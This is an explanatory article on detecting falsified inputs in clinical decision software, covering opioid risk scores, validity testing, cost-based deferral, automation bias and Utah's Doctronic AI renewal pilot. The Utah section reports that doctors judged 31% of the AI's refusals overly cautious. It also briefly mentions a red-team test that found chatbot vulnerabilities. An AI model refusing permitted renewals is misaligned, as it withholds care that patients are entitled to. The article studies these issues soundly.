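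The base rate alone could explain most of the gap. The researchers had no record of overdose deaths, so they predicted other outcomes. In the California data, they predicted treatment with addiction medicines, which about 1% of patients received. In the claims data, they predicted an opioid-related diagnosis, which about one patient had for every eight who didn't. At those rates, Bamboo Health's own sensitivity and specificity would give precisions of 3% and 27%. The reconstruction therefore isn't good evidence that the company misreported its results, but it shows how misleading the 75% figure would be to a doctor with an ordinary patient.

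The company's own test in a second state is more worrying. The score flagged 63% of the people who had died and 59% of those who hadn't, so a flag barely distinguished the two groups. Bamboo Health attributes the change partly to the spread of illegal opioids, which don't appear in prescription records, and has since introduced a new model. According to its *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), the new model flags 75% of the people in the same state who had died and 27% of those who hadn't. But in the new model's highest band of scores, 1.7% of people had died (about 30, compared with 1,700 who had not), against 1.3% of everyone in the test, although the number of deaths is small.

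### A risk score is not a lie detector

Epic's score predicts addiction or overdose, and NarxCare's compares a patient with people who died of an overdose, so neither measures lying. The 2024 manual describes a 56-year-old man whose only controlled drug in the past year was one prescription of testosterone. He scores 320, and the only contributing factors listed are his age and sex.

Doctors and pharmacists may still take a high score to mean that a patient is dishonest, because some of the inputs resemble the behaviour of someone who deceives several doctors to collect drugs. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which one in five patients who met a common definition of "doctor-and-pharmacy shopping" had cancer, which can require visits to many doctors. The philosophical article *Automated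 opioid risk scores* argues that such scores can cause epistemic injustice, the wrong of giving people's word less credit than it deserves.

In *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, KFF Health News interviewed Elizabeth Amirault, who has chronic pain. She said that in 2022, while she was at an Indiana hospital waiting for a scan before a hip replacement, a nurse practitioner told her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." A patient advocate told the same outlet that some people who lose their prescriptions turn to illegal drugs. These accounts show how staff can misuse a score, but not how often this happens.

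Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody should refuse a drug solely because of NarxCare, that NarxCare doesn't predict overdose deaths, and that it isn't meant to label or stigmatise patients. The company's 2023 overview describes a man with back pain who had seen 17 prescribers in a year, and says he may attend a clinic with many doctors or have trouble getting regular care. Critics doubt that these cautions are enough. In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that marketing material described the overdose score as a way to raise awareness, while user guides recommended actions at particular scores. They also found no study of whether using the score helps patients.

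The two sides also disagree about which data NarxCare uses. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, says Bamboo Health draws on court records and sexual trauma histories. It adds that poor and rural patients look risky when they pay cash or travel far for treatment. The company replies that NarxCare has never contained criminal or sexual assault histories and that its analytics do not use payment method, race or insurance status.

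The best evidence for NarxCare concerns a different output, the Narcotic Score, which summarises a patient's opioid prescriptions. In a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health, Cochran and colleagues compared the score with a World Health Organization questionnaire about risky drug use. The 1,523 participants were collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, according to Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2024). The CTN Library, which belongs to the research network behind the study, calls the score's accuracy "fair" and says the score could serve as a first screen in pharmacies.

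Buonora and colleagues are more critical of the score. They report a false-positive rate of 17%, with false positives most common among people who had worse pain or were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. They also object that the questionnaire relies on self-reports, which could bias the results in either direction. For example, a patient who hid risky drug use from the researchers would count as a false positive even if the score was right. The study supports using the score to decide whose history to look at more closely, which is also how the company describes its purpose.

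### How neuropsychologists test for feigned memory loss

People seeking compensation for a brain injury can gain by doing badly on a memory test. Neuropsychologists therefore add performance validity tests, which look hard but which most people with real memory problems can pass. A failure suggests that the patient's other results may understate their ability. The patient may have been pretending or just not trying.

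Researchers usually set the pass mark on a performance validity test so that no more than 10% of people who perform genuinely will fail. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites an average sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 90% for well-studied tests. It combined 47 studies of 6,484 patients in ordinary care and found that 16% failed. The rate was 10% in the four studies that excluded patients with something to gain and 16% in the rest.

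From these rates, Roor and colleagues calculate the probability that a failure correctly indicates an invalid performance for two patients with epilepsy. It is 43% for a patient who wants to return to work and 57% for one who is applying for disability benefits. They consider even 57% too low to settle the matter and recommend using several independent tests.

Both figures may be too high, because a failure rate is not a base rate. If a test fails 10% of genuine performers, a group in which everyone performs genuinely will have a failure rate of 10%. A correction for this is

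base rate = (failure rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For patients who may have something to gain, this gives an estimated base rate of (16 − 10) / (69 − 10), or about 10%, and a failed test is then correct 44% of the time rather than 57%. For the patient who wants to go back to work, the estimated base rate falls to zero. Both estimates are higher if the tests fail fewer than 10% of genuine performers, as some do. Software designers can make the same mistake if they treat the share of flagged inputs as the share of falsified ones. For example, the hypothetical check flags 6.5% of requests when only 2% are false.

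Neuropsychologists combine independent tests by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A test with 69% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate has a ratio of 6.9, so failing two would raise the probability of falsification from a 10% base rate to 84%. But the number of tests taken also matters. An honest patient who takes five independent tests, each with a 10% false-positive rate, has an 8% chance of failing at least two. With nine tests the chance is 23%, so software that runs dozens of checks can't treat any two flags as strong evidence.

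*Multivariate Models of Performance Validity* (Erdodi, 2022) describes an index that combines how many validity tests a patient failed with how badly they failed each one. Among 452 adults, it had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 97%. Erdodi also found that an "indeterminate" range between pass and fail was a legitimate result in its own right. However, Erdodi judged the index against other validity tests, which are also imperfect, so its real accuracy is less certain than these figures suggest.

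Researchers disagree about how common invalid performance is in ordinary care. Specialists expected 8% in a 2002 survey and 15% in a later one. A review by McWhirter and colleagues found failure rates above 25% for some tests and patient groups. Critics objected that the review included people with dementia or intellectual disabilities, who often fail without faking. Roor and colleagues left these groups out, but the rates in their studies still ranged from 0% to 72%. Rates depended heavily on the test, with 25% of patients failing the Word Memory Test and 9% failing the Test of Memory Malingering. A designer with no better evidence should calculate the result for a range of base rates, as in the table above, rather than pick one.

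Specificity can also differ between groups of patients. *Racial differences in positive findings on embedded performance validity tests* (2025) found that African American participants failed validity measures built into ordinary tests significantly more often, and suggested that the pass marks may need adjusting. A check that passes 95% of honest people overall could pass a much smaller share of honest people in a particular group.

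### Listing the other explanations

Bayes' rule can compare more than two explanations. Suppose the renewal service asks a patient whether anyone else prescribes them opioids. The patient says no, but the pharmacy database shows a second prescription. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 patients.

| Explanation | Patients it applies to | Share whose answer conflicts with the database | Conflicts |
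|---|---|---|---|
| Error: the database has merged two people with the same name | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Memory loss: the patient has forgotten the prescription | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Poor translation: the patient misunderstood the question | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Rare disease: the patient thinks of a team of specialists as one doctor | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Falsification: the patient is hiding a second supply | 100 | 80% | 80 |

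Lying is the most common explanation, but it accounts for only 80 of the 200 conflicts, so a patient whose answer conflicts with the database is more likely to be honest than lying.

Listing the explanations also shows what to check next. Comparing dates of birth and addresses would reveal merged records. If those details match, the chance that the patient is lying rises from 40% to 53%. The service could then ask again through an interpreter, naming the drug, the pharmacy and the date. Suppose this clears up every misunderstanding, reminds three-quarters of the forgetful patients and leads a quarter of the liars to admit the truth. Then 60 of the 70 patients who still say no (86%) are lying, and the other ten still don't remember.

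Leaving an explanation off the list has the same effect on the numbers as ruling it out. If the designers never thought of merged records, their software would start at 53% without checking anything. Designers should keep a row for causes they haven't thought of, and fill in the rest of the table from a random sample of cases that staff have investigated thoroughly. The sample shouldn't be limited to flagged cases, because that would leave out the liars whom the checks missed.

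### Why a motive is weak evidence

Every patient who reports losing opioid tablets would gain from a replacement, whether or not the report is true, so this motive has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that the report is false. Motives are useful earlier, when designers decide which inputs to check and choose a base rate for the setting. If that base rate comes from people with something to gain, counting the motive again against one of them would exaggerate the chance of falsification.

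Several studies collected by Roor and colleagues show that a motive to fail a validity test can be a poor predictor of failure. In a Canadian study, all 2,463 students were seeking a diagnosis that would entitle them to disability support, but only 9% failed one test and 11% another, about as many as one would expect if every student had performed genuinely. In a Spanish study of 77 people with substance use disorders, only one failed, although 36 were applying for disability payments. By contrast, 14 of 21 Portuguese patients with mild memory problems failed, although all were retired and had nothing obvious to gain. Most of them had less than six years of schooling, which makes honest failure more likely.

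A motive to falsify data is better evidence of falsification when its strength varies and the data vary with it. Suppose the monitoring vendor serves some clinics that pay for each day with a reading and others that pay a fixed monthly fee. If patients at the fixed-fee clinics miss five days a month and patients at the pay-per-day clinics never miss one, the payment terms probably contribute to the difference. The vendor might be making up readings at the pay-per-day clinics, or it might be phoning only those clinics' patients every morning to remind them.

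## Choosing an action and handing over to a clinician

Once the software has used the checks and the base rate to estimate how likely it is that someone falsified an input, it has to decide what to do. A 25% chance of falsification might be low enough to justify renewing a cholesterol drug but not a month of morphine. The software has six possible actions.

| Action | What the software does | Example |
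|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Uses the input as given | A patient's stated weight is 1 kg below the clinic's figure, and the dose is the same for both |
| Set the input aside | Answers from the remaining inputs | It ignores the vendor's pulse readings and uses the clinic's own |
| Recommend what is safe either way | Chooses an action that is acceptable whether or not the input is true | It suggests three days of opioid tablets instead of a month's supply |
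| Ask for verification | Requests evidence and waits | It asks the laboratory for the original creatinine result |
| Defer | Passes the decision to a named human, with the reasons | A doctor decides about a patient whose records show two different doses |
| Decline | Makes no recommendation | It turns down every request for a controlled drug |

The software can start by working out its recommendation twice, once with the doubtful input and once without. If the two recommendations match, the doubt doesn't affect this patient's treatment and the software can proceed.

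Setting an input aside can have the same effect as treating it as false. The older MELD formula needs a creatinine value, and the lowest it accepts is 1.0 mg/dL. A program that replaces a hospital's doubtful 2.9 with 1.0 lowers the candidate's score by about 10 points. It would be better to report the scores calculated with each value.

Declining is easiest to defend when the rule covers everyone, because the software then doesn't have to judge who is honest. If it declines one patient's request because it suspects that patient, it is disbelieving the patient and risks the same harm.

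### The cost of each mistake

Suppose that wrongly trusting a request costs 20, wrongly disbelieving it costs 100, and a check that always gives the right answer costs 2. The unit doesn't matter, only the ratios. If p is the probability of falsification, the expected costs are

trust: 20 × p

disbelieve: 100 × (1 − p)

check: 2

Trusting the input has the lowest expected loss when the chance of falsification, p, is below 10% (20p < 2). Disbelieving it has the lowest expected loss when p is above 98% (100(1 − p) < 2). Between 10% and 98%, the software should check. The table applies these thresholds to the invented renewal service with a 2% base rate, and adds a case where falsification is nearly certain.

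| Situation | Chance of falsification | Trust | Disbelieve | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request passes the first check | 0.4% | 0.1 | 99.6 | 2 | Trust |
| One flag | 25% | 5 | 75 | 2 | Check |
| Two independent flags | 84% | 16.8 | 16 | 2 | Check |
| Near-certain case | 99% | 19.8 | 1 | 2 | Disbelieve |

At a probability of 84%, checking the request is better than refusing it, because refusing has eight times the expected loss. If checking were not possible, refusing would be slightly better than trusting, since the two have equal expected loss at 100/120, or 83%.

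Few real checks always give the right answer. Suppose the only one available passes 10% of falsified inputs and fails 5% of honest ones. At a 25% chance of falsification, running it and acting on the result costs

2 + (0.25 × 0.10 × 20) + (0.75 × 0.05 × 100) = 6.25

Trusting the request outright would result in a loss of only 5. The check does more harm than good here because it leads the service to refuse some honest patients, which is the more harmful mistake.

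No check can settle whether a patient has really lost opioid tablets, so the third action in the list becomes useful. Suppose the harm from a three-day supply is 3 if the story is false, because the patient gains a few tablets, and 5 if it is true, because the patient has to make another trip to the pharmacy. The short supply then has the lowest expected harm for probabilities from about 23% to 97%. It also gives a doctor time to see the patient.

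The weight given to each mistake is a value judgement, and the mistakes harm different people. In the transplant case, wrongly trusting the hospital can kill a stranger further down the list, so both mistakes might be weighted at 100. The range for checking would then begin at 2% instead of 10%. Clinicians and patients should help set these weights, and a company that earns money from each approval shouldn't set them alone.

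People who learn the threshold will try to stay below it, so the service should also check some of the requests it would otherwise trust. Checking one in 20 of these at random adds only 0.1 to the average cost and means no one can be sure of escaping a check.

### Emergencies

The calculation so far assumes that waiting for a check does no harm. In an emergency, the delay can do more harm than the check itself. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department in pain and says he has sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. He asks for a strong opioid, but the hospital has no record of him. The American Society of Hematology's 2020 guidelines recommend pain relief within an hour of arrival. Ringing his usual hospital might take that long.

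Let wrongly refusing him cost 1,000, an hour's delay cost 300 if he is telling the truth, and wrongly trusting him still cost 20. If staff treat him while they make the call, they can stop after the first dose if his story proves false, which limits that cost to 4. At a 25% chance of falsification, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat without checking | 20 × 0.25 | 5 |
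| Check first, then treat | 2 + 300 × 0.75 | 227 |
| Refuse | 1,000 × 0.75 | 750 |
| Treat and check together | 2 + 4 × 0.25 | 3 |

Treating and checking together is the best option from 12.5% up to almost 99%. Below 12.5%, the call isn't worth making. Decision support for emergencies should therefore start the check and recommend treatment without waiting for the result.

This works only if staff can stop the treatment or limit its harm. A surgeon can't undo a liver transplant, so any check on the creatinine has to finish before the operation begins.

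### Teaching a model when to hand over

Machine learning researchers have studied deferral mostly for cases that are hard to judge, rather than cases with deliberately falsified inputs. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when it is confident enough. Chow gave the basic rule in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for passing on a case, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − d. For example, if the penalty for passing is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 90%.

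*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tested such a rule on a standard collection of photographs. It guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the correct label would be missing from the model's top five guesses for at most 2% of the images it answered. To meet this guarantee, the model left about 40% of the images unanswered.

*Learning to defer* also takes account of who will receive the case, since there is little point in passing on a scan that doctors misread more often than the model does. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases whether the AI or clinicians were more reliable at each level of the AI's score. On archived British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual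 two readers and an arbiter, without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

These results show that deferral can work well when the data is genuine, but neither method would reliably pass on the right cases if the data were falsified. The experiments in which supposed physicians misled GPT-4o showed that a plausible lie doesn't make a model less confident. CoDoC also assumes that clinicians will do about as well as they did in the past, but a radiologist who receives an edited scan sees the same false tumour that was in the model's input. The discrepancy therefore needs to trigger a handover, whatever the model's confidence, and the clinician needs some way to check the input.

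The software can hand over only as many cases as clinicians have time to review. The renewal service with a 2% base rate flags 650 of 10,000 requests. At five minutes each, a doctor would need 54 hours to review them, and would spend about three-quarters of that time on honest patients. The software should therefore run automatic checks against independent sources first, and pass on only the conflicts that remain.

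### Clinicians often follow wrong advice

Handing a decision to a clinician protects patients only if the clinician notices the software's errors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with written advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse under either label.

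*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study, led from the University of Michigan, in which 457 clinicians were asked to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model barely helped, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below the level without AI.

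Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings they were told came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. One group received correct ChatGPT advice on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The group given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given correct advice.

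The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate in only 7% of cases. In all these experiments, the clinicians had genuine patient data to check the advice against. A doctor who receives a recommendation based on a falsified creatinine result, along with the result itself, has less reliable data to check it against.

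### What the handover should contain

A useful handover gives the answer with and without the doubtful input, the discrepancy, and the check that would settle it. Here is one for the transplant candidate, assuming a bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dL and an INR (a measure of blood clotting) of 1.6.

| Part of the handover | Transplant example |
|---|---|
| Answer with the doubtful input | MELD score of 26 |
| Answer without it | MELD score of 16, using last week's creatinine |
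| Discrepancy | Creatinine was 0.9 last week, and the hospital has now entered 2.9 |
| Check that would settle it | Compare the entry with the analyser's own file, then retest the stored tube if doubt remains |

The two scores show the clinician how much the result depends on the input. The last row matters most because it tells the clinician which file to request to check the doubtful value. Without it, the clinician would have to guess whether the value is correct.

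The handover also needs a deadline and a default action if nobody replies by then. Otherwise, a request left in a queue over a weekend is effectively refused without anyone deciding to refuse it. The cost rule can determine the default, which for the opioid patient might be the three-day supply.

Showing the software's answers immediately may be a mistake. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2022), people judged wildlife photographs that an AI had passed on to them. They did better when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. This suggests that clinicians should see the discrepancy and record a provisional view before they see the two answers.

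There is evidence against relying too much on that order. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, so committing to a view can make people stubborn as well as careful. A safer design would ask for the result of the settling check before accepting a final decision, because that result doesn't depend on whose judgement the clinician trusts.

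### When the recipient has something to gain

A handover can also reach the person who falsified the data. If the transplant software prompts the coordinator who entered 2.9 to confirm the figure, a dishonest coordinator will confirm it. The head of department may have the same motive.

Most discrepancies still have innocent causes, and the hospital can correct a typing error faster than anyone else. The software can therefore ask the coordinator to review the entry, provided it doesn't accept the reply as proof. It should first secure the laboratory's original result and the provenance record so that nobody can alter them. If the laboratory's file doesn't settle the matter, the question should go to medical staff at the organisation that allocates the organs, because they don't gain when a particular hospital's patient moves up the list.

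In the monitoring case, the question should go to a clinician the clinic employs. Some monitoring companies also supply the nurses who review the readings, and those nurses work for the interested party. If a prescribing doctor might be falsifying a diagnosis, the question could go to a pharmacist or a doctor at another practice.

A renewal company gains from approving requests, so it shouldn't be free to choose who reviews the doubtful ones, or to change the reviewer unnoticed. Its contract with the hospital or regulator can name the reviewer, and someone outside the company can keep the log of handovers.

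It also helps to separate the treatment decision from any question about conduct. A clinician needs to decide today whether the patient gets the drug, while people with the power to investigate can determine later whether somebody lied. Utah divides complaints about its AI pilots this way, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Concerns about a licensed practitioner go to the state's licensing division, and complaints about deceptive business practices go to its consumer protection division.

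### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic illustrates several of these choices. It lets the company's AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, so the hypothetical opioid service would not be allowed. The office's general policy resembles the cost rule, in that the office is less willing to test a use when the harm from a wrong answer would be worse and harder to undo.

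The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a procedure for handing cases to a clinician. After the identity check, patients photograph an old prescription label or the pill bottle, and the AI compares the name on it with their identity. It then queries Surescripts, the shared pharmacy database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if any other information conflicts, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

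If the AI can't match the name or read the prescription, however, it declines and gives the patient an email address for technical support. Someone who recently changed their name after a wedding could be turned away. The office's later account of its prescribing pilots lists an identity mismatch as a reason to hand the case to a person, which is a better response.

The draft agreement sets out three phases. A doctor reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The office has since made the first phase stricter, so each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can advance.

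#### What the first results measure

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remainder, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the AI didn't approve a renewal, doctors considered the decision overly cautious 31% of the time.

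The 97% agreement rate is somewhat inflated. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so the extra review could raise the rate but never lower it. The State of Utah makes a fairer comparison in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, and reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

None of these figures measures how well the system handles false answers. The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient hid a side effect, the AI and the doctor would both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* points out that the doctors are also Doctronic's employees. Pharmacists work outside the company and can challenge any renewal, but their challenge goes to a Doctronic doctor. An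 outside evaluation has begun, and the evaluators could test this directly by comparing a sample of patients' answers with their medical records.

The state's slides describe the system's excess caution as good. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer unnecessary refusals would help honest patients, but any such change should also be tested on patients who give false answers.

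#### The red-team report and the objections

In a third-party red-team test, security researchers attacked a Doctronic chatbot and found potential vulnerabilities to hostile use. The company replied that the researchers hadn't tested the system used in Utah, which can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed and refers cases of unusual behaviour to a doctor.

The Utah Office of AI Policy says in its status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to "typical users". People who falsify data aren't typical users, so this offers limited reassurance here. The drug list is a better safeguard. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told MedCity News that he doubted there was a large black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. But patients can have reasons to lie other than resale. For example, someone afraid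 of losing a blood pressure drug may not mention dizzy spells.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Members had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use. They argued that each renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said officials had in effect told members they had no say, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

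The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It also says that several medical professionals examined the plan before launch, and it invites the board to help review the results. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

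The state's answer covers only the first phase, while much of the criticism concerns what follows. The American College of Physicians (2026) opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It argues that agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't establish safety on its own, and warns that doctors may come to trust the AI's recommendations too much. The experiments on wrong advice support that warning. If reviewers tend to approve whatever the AI recommends, agreement will be high even when the AI is wrong. The state could test for this by adding a few deliberately unsafe renewals to the queue and blocking them from being sent to a pharmacy.

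Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thought the pilot deserved careful analysis rather than dismissal. But she criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for harm, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Federal law is also unsettled. Some experts think the system falls under the FDA's authority, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for the agency's permission.

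#### The dispute over health records

A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but usually not why a doctor stopped one or what a blood test found. A full health record may also contain a doctor's suspicion that a patient is passing drugs to others. The Utah Office of AI Policy's memorandum of 6 May 2026 discusses three options for giving Doctronic's system access to such records.

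Option A would allow an AI renewal only if the company could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. Option B would require the company to recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, but patients could decline and give a reason. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office recommended Option B. It argued that many doctors and pharmacists already renew prescriptions without a full record, and that the drug list excludes the riskiest drugs. A strict requirement could also shut out people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But the office conceded that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Its account of the drug list is also not quite consistent. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet proposes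 a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

Option B does little to stop deliberate withholding, because a patient with something to hide can decline and cite privacy. Declining isn't evidence of dishonesty, since honest patients value their privacy too. This weakness may be tolerable for cholesterol tablets, which give few people a reason to lie. For opioids, where wrongly trusting a patient does more harm, Option A would be easier to justify, and people who have no record could use the video appointment.

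In the memorandum, the office also asks for extra checks on particular drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for instance, the AI should ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and new painkillers, and refer the case to a doctor if the patient answers yes to any of these questions. The questions identify at-risk patients who answer honestly, but someone who wants the renewal can answer no. The office therefore also wants current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days, which are harder to get around. It also proposed removing Doctronic's malpractice disclaimer.

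#### The position at the end of 2026

The office has removed flecainide and butalbital from Doctronic's list. Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the memorandum had proposed to drop it. Butalbital is a sedative that is used in some headache tablets and can cause dependence. Its presence on the original list shows that excluding controlled drugs doesn't exclude every drug that people might misuse.

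Seven months after launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The agreement ran until October 2026 and could continue after that only if the office made a new decision. In its published answers, the office doesn't announce an extension or a move to the second phase.

Utah has authorised other pilots, some with stricter terms. Legion Health's AI must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would not have met that standard. In October, Nolla Health announced that it had permission to use AI to issue first prescriptions for mild acne. Initially, two independent doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.

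## Wording a doubt without making an accusation

A clinician who takes over a doubtful case usually reads the software's description of the problem before looking at the data, and the patient may read it later. Designers must write this description without knowing whether the problem comes from error, rare illness or falsification. A flag should therefore give the two facts that conflict, the source and date of each, the innocent explanations that fit, and the next check to make. It should not mention motive, because the software has no evidence of one.

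The estimated chance of falsification should also stay out of the text. The software needs the figure to choose an action, and auditors need it in a log. But a record that reads "25% chance of falsification" presents someone who is probably honest as a possible liar, and a busy reader may remember only the suspicion.

### What doubting words do to later readers

Goddu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Words Matter?*, gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease and severe pain. The neutral note recorded how many pain crises he had each year and that he typically needed opioids for them. The other described him as dependent on narcotics and a frequent visitor to the emergency department. Readers of the second note viewed him less favourably and chose less aggressive pain treatment, although the medical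 facts were the same. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disbelief, because the second note also contained unflattering details about his social life. Trainees may also treat a real patient differently from one in a questionnaire.

*Testimonial Injustice* (Beach et al., 2021) examined 9,251 notes from a US clinic for signs of disbelief: verbs such as "claims" and "insists", quotation marks around patients' words, and sentences that present a symptom as something the patient says. Notes about Black patients had 48% higher odds of containing a quotation and 25% higher odds of containing a doubting word than notes about white patients. A quotation can be a careful record, so these counts don't prove that the doctors disbelieved anyone. Still, a language model trained on such notes could reproduce the pattern.

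The third feature in that study complicates the wording rule, because a flag has to name its sources and "the patient reports" can itself suggest doubt. Using the same verb for every source avoids this. A flag would then read, "The patient reported having no tablets, the pharmacy reported dispensing them, and the hospital reported a creatinine of 2.9."

### Notices for the three cases

A bad notice about the opioid renewal might read:

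> Possible drug-seeking. Patient claims to have "lost" a month's opioids after nine days.

A better one is longer but contains no verdict:

> The pharmacy reported dispensing 30 days of morphine tablets on 3 March. On 12 March, the patient reported losing them. The patient may have mislaid them, someone may have taken them, or the bag may never have left the pharmacy. The next check is to ask the pharmacy whether anyone signed for the bag.

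Designers can test a notice by imagining a doctor reading it aloud to the patient. The doctor could read the second version aloud by changing only "the patient" to "you".

In the transplant case, a bad notice would be:

> Creatinine inflated to raise MELD score. Coordinator to justify.

A good notice would be:

> The hospital reported a creatinine of 2.9 mg/dL to the allocation database on 14 May at 11:02. The laboratory's analyser reported 0.9 that morning. A typing error, a later sample or a mix-up between patients could explain the difference. The next check is for the laboratory to send all of this patient's results for 14 May to the allocation office by 15:00.

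This identifies the entry but not the coordinator. The provenance record already holds the name for anyone with the authority to investigate.

A clinic that writes to its monitoring vendor may be tempted to threaten:

> Your company is sending us fabricated readings. Explain within 48 hours or we will report you for fraud.

It would do better to send this:

> Cuff 0417 reported a pulse of 60 and a blood pressure of 128/76 every morning from 1 to 21 June. Blood pressure normally varies from day to day. A cuff that resends its last stored value, or a fault in the data link, could cause identical readings. Please send the cuff's own log for these dates, with times and sequence numbers, by 30 June.

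The good notice leaves out the patient's medical history, which the vendor doesn't need. Any notice could prompt a dishonest vendor to disguise its made-up readings better, so the clinic should save its own copy of the data and question patients before writing to the vendor. The clinic also has no reason to mention its other checks.

Software should use this format for every discrepancy, including those nobody would think deliberate, such as a duplicated blood test. If the careful wording appeared only when falsification was likely, staff would soon learn to read it as an accusation of lying.

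### Graded terms for perplexing illness in children

British paediatricians face a similar problem when a parent may be exaggerating or inventing a child's illness. *Perplexing Presentations (PP) / Fabricated or Induced Illness (FII) in Children* (2021), guidance from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, defines a series of terms for such cases. Which term applies depends on what doctors have established so far.

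The series starts with *alerting signs*. Most are discrepancies, such as symptoms that only the parent has seen, or a large reported blood loss with no fall in haemoglobin. Others concern the parent's behaviour, such as seeking many medical opinions or making frequent complaints. RCPCH stresses that these signs "are not evidence of FII" and that one sign alone is unlikely to indicate fabrication.

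A *perplexing presentation* means there are alerting signs and the child's true state of health is unclear, but doctors see no immediate risk of serious harm. They explain the term to the parents and tell them what the assessment will involve. When a school raises the concern, professionals should avoid the term "fabricated or induced illness" because nobody has yet assessed the child's health.

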